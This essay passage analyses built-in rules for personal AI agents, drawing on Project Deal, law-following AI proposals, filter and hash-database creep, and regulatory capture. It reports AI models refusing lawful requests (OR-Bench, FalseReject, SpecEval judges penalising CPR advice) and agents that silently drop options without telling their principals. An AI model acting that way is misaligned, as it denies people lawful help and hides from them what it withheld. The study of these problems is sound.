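A new law takes effect unevenly. Police forces have to learn about it, prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and judges in different places interpret it differently for years. The delay is often unfair, but it lets the first bad results appear in a few cases before the law affects everyone.

Software that its maker can change remotely has no such delay. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called devices of this kind "tethered appliances" and warned that they make "perfect enforcement" possible. One of his examples is the video recorder company TiVo's patent suit against its rival EchoStar. In 2006 a Texas judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, but EchoStar could have carried it out remotely, whereas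 a court that outlawed a printed book would have to send people to search houses.

With agents, the same kind of order would change what people can do as well as what they own. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose reading of a law immediately binds every law-following agent. Even if every judge were honest, one judge's peculiar philosophy or mistake would have nationwide effects, and the pressure on judges would grow with the stakes. They suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country hear such disputes first. This would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but an error by the panel would still affect every agent at once.

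A correction would also reach every agent at once, which is an advantage over law, where people can spend years in prison under a reading that a higher court later rejects. The danger comes before anyone notices the error. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that a market with millions of nominally independent participants can behave as if it had only a handful if they all think alike. If a mistaken update stopped every agent from signing a common kind of lease, the landlords and tenants would all be stuck at once, and no agents would still be following the old rule to show that it was harmless.

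### What the principal never sees

A driver who obeys a speed limit knows that she could have gone faster, but the user of a personal agent sees only what the agent proposes. If a built-in rule excludes the best flight or the most effective complaint letter, the agent may offer the next best without mentioning that anything is missing.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether people would notice. It describes a week-long market that the company held among 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents, with $100 each to spend, then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

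The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the one that counted, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller each time. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

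The employees with Haiku did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could explain. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference to prices or sales, so the model mattered most, and the participants hadn't chosen it.

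Baronchelli explains the result by saying that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That describes ordinary use of a single agent, but in the experiment's survey, participants saw their results from all four markets, without being told how the markets differed. Many still didn't prefer the better agent's results, perhaps because a difference of a few dollars is hard to notice when the bundles of second-hand goods also differ.

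Project Deal tested the effect of model strength, not the effect of constraints. All the agents could make the same kinds of deal, so the experiment couldn't show whether people notice a missing option. The participants were also volunteers from the company that made the models, trading for small sums. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that people can be worse off because of their agent without realising it. A hidden constraint might be even harder to notice, because people can't compare prices for an option they never see. But an agent that tells its principal "I'm not allowed to do that" would reveal more than one that negotiates poorly.

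### Four conditions for rules built into the system

Hu and Rong defend built-in rules despite these costs because they are concerned with systems that the law can't reach. In 2024 a court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The service kept running because it consisted of programs on a blockchain that no one could switch off. Hu and Rong therefore propose governing AI systems of this kind through the protocols they run on. This moves power to the people who make the chips, maintain the protocols and certify the equipment, who are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they replace.

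Their four conditions are meant to keep this power in check. Legitimacy requires that someone with the right to authorise the rule has done so. An elected government's building code authorises a fire exit, but a protocol often has no comparable authorisation, and votes among holders of a digital token favour the rich and have low turnout. Contestability requires a working procedure for challenging and revising the rule. If nobody can alter the code, censors can't change it, but neither can people who want to correct an injustice. Transparency requires publishing both the code and a readable account of the values and compromises in it. Non-domination, in Pettit's sense, has to hold against designers, wealthy investors and operators.

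Hu and Rong concede that no existing proposal meets all four. A company's private rules for its agents do worst on legitimacy. Rules from an elected legislature have a much better claim to legitimacy, and the most developed proposal for built-in rules starts with such rules.

### Binding agents to public law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI: agents that would be loyal to their principals but would refuse to break the law for them. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when disobedience would be bad for its principal, for instance because the police might find out. They describe the duty to obey the law as a side constraint, the form Nozick gave to rights.

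Their main argument is about legitimacy. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and many people concluded that a few employees were building their politics into everyone's software. O'Keefe and colleagues think any developer who chooses values for its models invites this complaint. The law isn't always just, but elected representatives make it, its sources are known, and courts settle what it means. Under this proposal, a family that objected to the ban on unproven air prices could take its complaint to a legislature or a court instead of having to ask a company to change its mind.

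The proposal also takes some power away from the programmers who translate laws into code. Earlier scholars assumed that every law would need this translation, as in the speed-limit experiment, but current models can read statutes and judgments directly. An agent that reasons about the law can also apply its exceptions, including those for emergencies. But somebody still has to decide how the agent should interpret the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should be a textualist, who follows a law's words, or a purposivist, who follows its aims. The programmers in the speed-limit experiment were divided in a similar way, with some told to apply the letter of the limit and others its intent.

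Agents would still block test cases if they acted on their predictions of what a court would decide. This approach would tie them to a human institution, though they would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. An agent advising Estelle Griswold in 1961 would have predicted a conviction and refused to help open the clinic. It would have been right about the trial, but its refusal would have prevented the appeal that changed the law. If every agent behaved this way, courts would hear fewer of the cases that lead them to change their minds.

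O'Keefe and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect that agents should sometimes be able to do things that may be unlawful, because nobody expects perfect compliance with every law and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may run. Whoever set that limit would have a control much like the threshold in the street example. An agent that may act when it is 60 per cent sure its action is lawful has many more options than one that must be 95 per cent sure.

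### Perfect obedience and the power of the state

If every agent followed the law, the state would get more obedience than any government has had. The workshop report compares this with perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. It cites research on what would happen if comprehensive automatic monitoring replaced selective enforcement of European data protection law. Rules that regulators now rarely enforce would start to affect people in ways that legislators never intended. Legislatures often write broad offences and trust prosecutors to use them sparingly. Agents that obeyed the full text would apply such a law as broadly as its wording allows from the first day.

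The proposal also restrains the state, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest there. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison. AI henchmen would carry them out. Suing or prosecuting officials afterwards is a weak remedy, because legal immunity often protects them and a president can pardon them. Agents that refused illegal orders would prevent the abuse.

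Law-following agents take power away from officials who break the law, but they add to the power of those who make and interpret it. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a government agent could refuse to follow one. If it couldn't, a president might get agents to treat an illegal order as lawful by reinterpreting the law. And no law-following agent, inside or outside government, would help anyone resist a law that was valid but unjust.

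The strength of the objection depends on which laws agents must follow and whose agents must follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and are unsure whether to require law-following outside government and other high-stakes settings. If agents perfectly obeyed bans on murder, extortion and fraud, the state would gain little power that most citizens would want to deny it. The danger grows if the requirement covers every personal agent and every regulation, because each law added to the requirement would then take full effect without the delays, exceptions and quiet refusals that limit laws today.

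## How narrow prohibitions widen

Few people would worry about agents that could not commit murder, extortion or fraud. The danger lies in the prohibitions that, according to step 4 of the argument, someone will add later. People can stretch the wording of a rule, or use the machinery built for one rule to enforce another. They can adopt a rule in an emergency and keep it afterwards. Whoever applies a rule may also forbid more than it requires, as a precaution. All of this has happened, but some narrow rules have stayed narrow.

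### From fraud to harmful influence

Hart's best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. A general word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where someone has to choose, which Hart called open texture. He didn't regard it as a defect, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and would often choose badly if they tried to settle them all in advance. But whoever decides the fringe cases can widen or narrow a ban without amending it.

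If those decisions went either way equally often, the ban wouldn't grow. *Concept Creep* (2016), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, gives a reason to expect widening. It traces how psychologists' use of words such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice changed over several decades. The concepts spread outwards to new kinds of case and downwards to milder ones. Early bullying researchers used the word for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Later researchers applied it to adults at work and to messages online, and some stopped requiring repetition or intent. Haslam didn't conclude that this was bad, since a wider concept of abuse can protect people the old one left out.

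Prohibitions may widen partly because they succeed. In a 2018 experiment, the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed volunteers hundreds of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when volunteers looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Warning people about the effect didn't get rid of it. A fraud ban that worked well might therefore lead its enforcers to see fraud in conduct they would once have ignored. A program with a fixed definition wouldn't drift this way, but the people who revise the definition could.

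The traditional safeguard is to allow a ban only if it prevents harm to others, as John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859). The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) that this safeguard had stopped working, because supporters of almost every prohibition now argued in terms of harm. For example, according to the "broken windows" theory of policing, begging and loitering encourage serious crime, so a city could ban them as harmful. Mill's principle requires some harm before the state may act, but gives no way to compare harms. A rulebook that banned only "harmful acts" would have the same weakness.

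A fraud ban could widen by small steps on the street with the asthmatic child. At each step, someone could point to a real gap in the previous rule:

| Rule | What the family's agent may no longer do | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud | Invent a child with asthma to collect fees | It is a lie told for money |
| No misleading statements | Call the street "heavily polluted" on the strength of one bad week's readings | True facts can deceive |
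| No manipulation | Send drivers a true account of the child's last asthma attack | Pity can override judgement |
| No harmful influence | Send other streets accurate figures and urge them to charge for fumes too | Dearer deliveries hurt poor households |

The second rule no longer requires a lie or an intention to deceive. The third requires no deception, only a suspect method of persuasion. The fourth depends only on the effect, so it forbids an honest political campaign.

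Versions of the middle two rules already exist. Since 2005, European consumer law has treated a trader's claim as misleading if its presentation deceives the average consumer, even when the facts are correct. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But legislators debated these as separate laws and gave each its own limits, rather than reinterpreting a ban on fraud. These laws are therefore weak evidence that narrow prohibitions widen.

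A better test comes from an American statute of 1872, which made it a federal crime to use the post for fraud. By the 1980s, lower courts were applying it to officials who had deprived the public of "honest services", even when nobody had lost money or property. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1987, but Congress wrote it into the law the next year. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 2009 that the new words would seem to cover an employee who phones in sick to go to a ball game. In 2010 the Court limited those words to bribes and kickbacks.

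The meaning of "fraud" therefore widened, and a court outside the prosecutors' control narrowed it 22 years after Congress acted. The court could do so because convicted people appealed. Built-in enforcement would have prevented those appeals.

### A filter that found new uses

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. A charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, supplies the list of web addresses to block and updates it twice a day. Cleanfeed first picks out requests to servers that host something on the list and lets all other traffic through. It then compares those requests with the exact addresses, so it can block one page and leave the rest of the server open.

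BT knew that others might want to use its Cleanfeed filter. *Newzbin2* (McIntyre, 2011) quotes a BT director's assurance from 2004 that the company "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought copyright owners were unlikely to sue BT, but seven years later the Hollywood studios sued to make it block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. A film industry representative said the studios picked BT because it was the largest internet provider and already had Cleanfeed.

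BT lost in July 2011. The court rejected its arguments that the order would require general monitoring of its customers and that no law clearly provided for it, according to the European legal database IRIS Merlin. The judge, Richard Arnold, observed that the order merely required BT to use a system it "already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and didn't claim that it would cost too much. Under the final order, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces, BT could comply by using Cleanfeed.

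Later orders were much easier to get. Arnold (2014), in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, notes that the providers never appealed and soon stopped opposing applications, so the court dealt with most of them on paper. By October 2014, film studios, record companies and football's Premier League had obtained orders against about forty sites. An unopposed application cost the studios around £14,000 per site. When a blocked site moved, the rightsholders could add the new address by notifying the providers, without going back to court.

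The *Cartier* case then extended blocking to trade marks. Richemont, which owns the Cartier and Montblanc brands, wanted the five largest providers to block six sites selling fake jewellery, watches and pens. Parliament had specifically empowered the courts to order blocking for copyright, but not for trade marks. Arnold ruled that the court's general authority to grant injunctions was enough. He ordered the providers to block the sites, ten years after BT had launched its filter against child abuse.

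It's less clear how much the filter itself contributed. The power to block for copyright came from a statute that applied to providers with or without a filter. Sky built a second system solely for copyright orders, and TalkTalk never used its child-abuse filter for anything else, but their customers still lost access to the pirate sites. Limiting each filter to one purpose therefore didn't keep the rules narrow. However, Cleanfeed did weaken BT's defence in the first case, which set the pattern for the others.

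In 2010, Parliament passed a separate law that would have let ministers give the courts wider powers to block websites. The communications regulator reviewed it and doubted that it would be effective. Six days after the Newzbin2 ruling, in which a court began to use a different blocking power, the government announced that it would not bring the 2010 provisions into force.

Some enforcement software does stay narrow. Since the early 2000s, Photoshop has included code, supplied by a group of central banks, that stops people from editing pictures of many banknotes. Photographers would like similar protection for their own pictures, but Photoshop still opens them. The code has a precise target, and very few institutions issue banknotes, so few people can ask for the same protection.

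A check built into personal agents would resemble Cleanfeed more than the banknote code. To stop fraud, it might have to examine whom an agent is paying, for what, and what the agent has told the payee. The same information would be enough to enforce trade sanctions, collect parking fines or stop people under 18 from buying energy drinks. Cleanfeed could only compare web addresses with a list, but a model that can read and judge a transaction could enforce almost any written rule, and adding another would take almost no extra work.

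### Rules that outlast the emergency

The American economic historian Robert Higgs described a third route in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The US federal government grew sharply during both world wars and the Great Depression. It shrank after each crisis, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, which turns freely in one direction and resists turning back. Part of his explanation is that people get used to what the government did in the crisis and object less the next time.

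Governments can also use emergency laws in peacetime. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. But wartime food rationing ended soon after the Second World War, so the ratchet describes the growth of government as a whole and doesn't predict whether a particular rule will last.

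In a more recent case, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed at the end of 2016 to share a database of hashes of terrorist material. A hash is a number computed from a picture or video, and a company can use it to recognise a copy without having the original. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the companies founded in 2017, runs the database.

Executives had resisted the idea earlier in 2016 because people disagree about what counts as terrorism. According to Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), they changed their minds after European politicians threatened to legislate in response to the attacks in Paris and Brussels. In Just Security's *GIFCT*, a press-freedom advocate recalls warning the founding companies that a tool built for one purpose could be used for others. The companies replied that they would use it only for extremely limited purposes.

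GIFCT's own history of the categories its database accepts lists only expansions. At first, it accepted images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and GIFCT added footage that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to banned material.

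The footage category now extends beyond terrorism in the ordinary sense. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes it as covering "terrorist or mass violence attacks", and the list includes shootings at a bank in Kentucky and a high school in Iowa. A single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for almost 120,000 hashes, more than the Christchurch attack does. Members now also label material by type, and about three quarters of the labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", which Just Security calls one of the most ambiguous categories.

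Some of the widening had a good reason. The UN list named only Islamist groups, so the database ignored far-right propaganda, however violent. In 2021, GIFCT's director said the organisation also wanted to deal with racially motivated and far-right extremism, as ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists* reports. Widening a rule or dropping it would each resolve a complaint of unequal treatment, but hardly anyone will propose dropping it after a massacre.

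GIFCT has also set limits in its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), which excludes material produced by official government bodies from the behavioural categories and requires a recognisable sign of violent extremism. The database has nearly stopped growing. GIFCT reported about 320,000 distinct items in mid-2021 and 370,000 the following year. The count reached 408,000 at the end of 2024 and was the same a year later. Just Security complained in 2020 that companies could add hashes but not remove them. By 2024 they could remove them, and GIFCT (2025) reports that a clean-up slightly reduced the total number of hashes that year. Higgs's ratchet describes the categories fairly well, but it describes the database's contents much less well.

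Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms cooperate to remove material or people without adequate oversight. Cooperation began with child abuse images, where nearly everyone agrees on the definition and the harm. It then spread to terrorism and foreign influence campaigns, and politicians proposed extending it to hate speech and faked videos. Each time, people raised concerns about free speech but accepted the new arrangement because its scope was supposed to stay narrow. Supporters of the next extension then cited it as a precedent.

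Douek mainly objects that nobody outside the companies can inspect the database or find out who added an item, so one company's mistake can spread to the others. Judging by GIFCT's figures, the companies rarely check one another's work. By the end of 2025, members had commented on only about 2 per cent of the hashes, nearly always to agree. A company may also have already deleted the original under privacy law, leaving nothing to check the hash against.

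Douek also shows that sharing can make censorship more precise. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that a young Polish man ran alone, had become popular with Islamic State supporters. He couldn't read Arabic and might have had to remove everything written in it, but the database let him remove particular items instead.

### Forbidding too much, to be safe

The owner of JustPaste.it would have been thinking mainly about the blame for leaving propaganda online. A little arithmetic shows how blame can widen a rule that nobody has changed. Suppose a provider suffers blame H when its agent allows a harmful act and blame B when it blocks a harmless one. If the chance that an act is harmful is p, allowing it costs the provider pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. The provider does better to block whenever

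p > B / (B + H)

A provider can be blamed for allowing a harmful act or for blocking a harmless one. If the blame is the same for both, it blocks acts that are more likely than not to be harmful. If the blame for allowing harm is 99 times greater, it blocks any act with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. Given 1,000 requests that each have a 2 per cent chance of harm, it would block them all, and about 980 would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but providers usually get more blame for allowing harm, because a fraud victim can go to a newspaper, while someone whose agent passed over a lawful bargain may never find out.

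Platforms have made many mistakes of this kind. Douek reports that YouTube deleted more than a hundred thousand videos from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses. In 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive that more than 500 of its pages were terrorist propaganda. One page held Project Gutenberg's collection of out-of-copyright books, and another held recordings of the Grateful Dead. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made might have been mistakes.

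AI models also refuse lawful requests. *OR-Bench* (2025), by Justin Cui and colleagues, tested models on harmful questions and on harmless ones worded to look dangerous. Models that refused more of the harmful questions also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *FalseReject* (2025), by Zhehao Zhang and colleagues, found that unnecessary refusals persisted across 29 leading models. Both studies chose questions likely to cause trouble, so their results are a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary users.

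Measurements on real traffic are more encouraging. In 2025 Anthropic described filters that screen conversations for help with weapons, mainly chemical and biological ones. An early version refused too many harmless questions. A later version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company described a successor that refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

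A provider that measures its unnecessary refusals can therefore greatly reduce them, at least for a narrow ban. Even at a rate of 0.05 per cent, an agent that checked a hundred actions a day would needlessly block one about every three weeks. A microbiologist would be blocked more often than a florist, because more of a microbiologist's questions resemble weapons research. Those filters also enforce only one ban, on a subject that most people never raise, whereas a ban on misleading statements would apply to nearly everything an agent writes.

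Enforcing a rule too literally can also widen it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules that AI companies had published for their own products, with other AI models as judges. One of OpenAI's rules required the company's assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to include a disclaimer and give only generic advice. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as breaking the rule. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. They note that developers increasingly use such rules to train models. A model trained on those verdicts might learn to withhold first aid from people who need it at once.

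### How a rulebook fills up

Rules can accumulate even if nobody wants a large rulebook, because the number in force depends on how long they last as well as on how often people add them. If a authority adds a rules a year and each lasts L years on average, the number in force settles at

S = a × L

With illustrative figures of 3 new rules a year and an average lifetime of 50 years, the number of rules settles at 150. At that point, 150 ÷ 50 = 3 rules lapse each year, which balances the additions.

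The rulebook takes a long time to reach its final size. If it starts empty and 2 per cent of the rules lapse each year, it contains about 27 rules after ten years and 95 after fifty. The people who adopted the first few might see nothing alarming for a decade. Cutting either the average lifetime of a rule to ten years or additions to three every five years would reduce the final number to 30. Refusing a new rule after a disaster is hard, so it may be easier to make old rules expire sooner.

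The model assumes that additions stay constant. If existing rules create a need for further rules, such as definitions, exceptions and bans on evasion, additions will rise with the size of the rulebook. Suppose every 100 rules lead to 4 new ones a year while 2 lapse. The rulebook then never reaches a stable size, but grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years.

GIFCT's hashes are single items, not rules, but they illustrate how much removal matters. In 2025 its members added about 123,500 hashes and the total rose by about the same amount, so they can't have removed many. In 2024 the total fell slightly because members had reviewed their old entries.

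Counting rules also misses much of the growth described above. When judges stretched "fraud" to include "honest services", the number of rules stayed the same. Over-cautious enforcement also widens a prohibition without adding a rule. Five broad rules might forbid more than 150 precise rules do.

### When the rule-maker loosens the rules

Some large rule-makers have loosened their rules. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and lifted several restrictions on what users may say about immigration and gender. It kept automated removal for severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but planned to act on most lesser ones only after a user complained. Zuckerberg said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had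 fallen by about half within a few months.

OpenAI has loosened its rules too. In early 2025, a new version of its Model Spec endorsed "intellectual freedom". Ahmed and colleagues suggest this may explain why its models were better than others at avoiding judgemental refusals. In October 2026, OpenAI retired much of the document's detailed style guidance, saying that more capable models need to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

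The change at Meta is stronger evidence than the one at OpenAI, because Meta removed actual prohibitions, for billions of users, after years in which its rules had mostly grown. OpenAI replaced detailed guidance on how a model should write with judgement, but kept its firm limits on what a model may do. That change could even give OpenAI more control, because a short, general rule leaves more cases open to interpretation, and what a model does in those cases depends on how OpenAI trains it.

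Meta's loosening of its rules is a counterexample to step 4 if the step means that rules only ever widen. Public anger, commercial interest and current politics can push a rule-maker in either direction, and Meta made its change two weeks before a new president took office. Step 4 is more defensible as the claim that a rulebook will probably widen over the long run, because rule-makers add rules after disasters more reliably than they remove them in calm periods. A few years of loosening are compatible with that claim, but enough of them would count against it.

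Meta's change also supports step 2, the claim that someone holds the power to change the rules. Zuckerberg rewrote the company's rules "in a single stroke" (Stanger, 2026, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*), without consulting the Oversight Board that Meta had set up. Users who had found the old rules oppressive gained freedom, those who had relied on them lost protection, and neither group had a say. In the street example, an authority that can lower the threshold t at will can also raise it. Hobbes's test for a sovereign was the power to repeal laws at will, and a rule-maker who loosens the rules shows that power.

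The Supreme Court's decision on honest services was a different kind of loosening. Congress had written the broad law and prosecutors had enforced it, but a court that answered to neither narrowed it, and prosecutors could not restore the wider reading on their own. An outside body able to overrule a rule authority offers more protection than the authority's promise to keep its rules few or its record of having cut them.

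### Where content moderation is a poor guide

Most of these cases are about speech and websites, whereas personal agents would mostly buy, book and negotiate. Theft and non-payment have fewer borderline cases than "glorification" or "hate", and courts have been ruling on them for centuries. A rulebook that prohibited only acts like theft and non-payment would probably widen more slowly than a platform's speech rules, at least until it started using words like "misleading".

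The cases are also a biased sample. Scholars write about Cleanfeed because its use spread, while TalkTalk's filter, which did not spread, gets one short paragraph in a judgment about counterfeit watches. Nobody seems to have followed a whole set of narrow bans from the start, so there is no good estimate of how often they widen.

A social network earns little from any single post, so it loses almost nothing by removing a doubtful one. The provider of a personal agent has a customer who wanted the flight or the flat, and who will notice at least some of the refusals and may cancel if the agent keeps refusing lawful tasks. This should make B larger relative to H than it is for a social network, and so reduce over-caution. The effect will be weaker for refusals the customer never sees and for rules that bind every competitor equally.

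GIFCT's database also leaves more room for choice than a shared rulebook would. A company that finds a match decides under its own policies whether to remove the material. Members can leave, as X, formerly Twitter, did in 2025. A person whose post Facebook removes can often put it on another site the same day. If all agents obeyed one rulebook, a person whose agent refused to make a payment would get the same refusal from every other agent.

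## Who gains control of the rules

When every agent refuses the same things, the rule behind those refusals becomes valuable to anyone who can influence it. A hotel chain that persuaded one booking site to drop its cheaper rivals would still lose customers to them through other sites. If the chain got a rule against those rivals into the shared rulebook, its customers' agents could not book them anywhere. Economists have spent more than fifty years studying how organised groups obtain rules like this, and their explanation starts with who has a reason to pay attention to the rules.

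### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

The best-known account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

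Stigler argued that an industry with political influence seeks rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it, while a rule can keep them out. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

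A hypothetical example shows why the losers put up with this. Suppose a new rule lets agents book only through certified travel sites, which costs 50 million people £2 a year each and earns four large sites £15 million each. The public loses £100 million and the sites gain £60 million, so the rule does more harm than good. Each site would still be willing to spend £1 million lobbying for it, while a traveller would lose more than £2 worth of time just reading the proposal. Voting doesn't help much either, because voters have to weigh hundreds of issues in a single choice.

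Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected stricter limits where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where farmers owned many lorries or the roads were good. The data fit all three predictions, and together the three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways especially blatantly, allowing a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

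Stigler's results for occupational licences were much weaker. The size of an occupation and its concentration in cities explained between 1 and 33 per cent of the variation in when states began to license it. ProMarket, an economics site, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article, and the licensing figures support this criticism.

Personal agents might give the public more influence over rules. Stigler expected politics to respond better to ordinary people if learning about an issue and expressing a view became easier. An agent could read every proposed rule, notice that its principal would lose £2, and object with almost no effort from the principal. But this would help only if rule-makers took the objections seriously. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of public comments, left out mass campaigns because earlier research had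 found that they have little measurable influence on final rules. Rule-makers might treat fifty million objections written by agents as another mass campaign.

### Knowledge that only the industry has

Officials who need an industry's help can end up favouring it, even without any bribe or threat. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance about AI turn to experts, who often work for the dominant companies. To decide whether agents are misleading customers, for example, a rule authority would need records of what the agents told people and how they behaved in tests. The providers would hold most of those records and could choose which to offer.

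Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

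But companies have other channels, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. They may also divide the work with their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies did. Counting citations also misses the information that matters most for a rulebook, which is what a company knows about its own product and nobody else can cite.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the price of compliance

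A rule that mainly served an industry would be hard to defend in public, so it helps the industry if another group wants the rule for moral reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, named this kind of alliance after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists object to drinking, and the bootleggers sell more illegal alcohol when the legal shops are shut. The two groups can support the same law without meeting or approving of each other.

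Yandle once assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they didn't understand economics. After joining the government, he found that many of them understood it well, and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Regulators also had their own reasons to like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. For instance, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, though a single target for the whole plant would have cleaned the air as much for far less money.

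Rules that apply equally to every provider can still hurt small ones. Suppose each provider must pay £10 million a year to certify that its agents don't commit fraud. That comes to 10p a user for a provider with 100 million users, and £100 a user for one with 100,000. The small provider would probably close, and someone who runs an agent at home couldn't afford certification. Consumer groups would support the requirement because it protects people from fraud, and the largest providers might support it too, since they would face less competition.

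Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two real examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires drug trials that large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks left the market after the financial reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm. Certification could be worth having too, but it would leave people with fewer providers to switch to, which is relevant to step 5 of the argument.

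The groups that seek rules for their own benefit might not be AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that lawyers, universities, health care, the media and many other groups would try to influence a central AI regulator. Personal agents take work from some of these groups when they draft a will or dispute a medical bill. A ban on "unqualified advice" would protect some people from bad wills, but it would also protect lawyers' fees by keeping agents from competing with them.

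### How to tell capture from suspicion

Almost every rule benefits somebody, so scholars can easily find a group that gained and accuse it of capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014) think they do this far too often. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* discusses a letter that scholars have quoted for decades. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the first federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to see things the railways' way. The letter is good evidence of what Olney hoped for, but it doesn't show that the regulator came to side with the railways.

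Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of three things before anyone claims capture:

- an account of the public interest that others could dispute and show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

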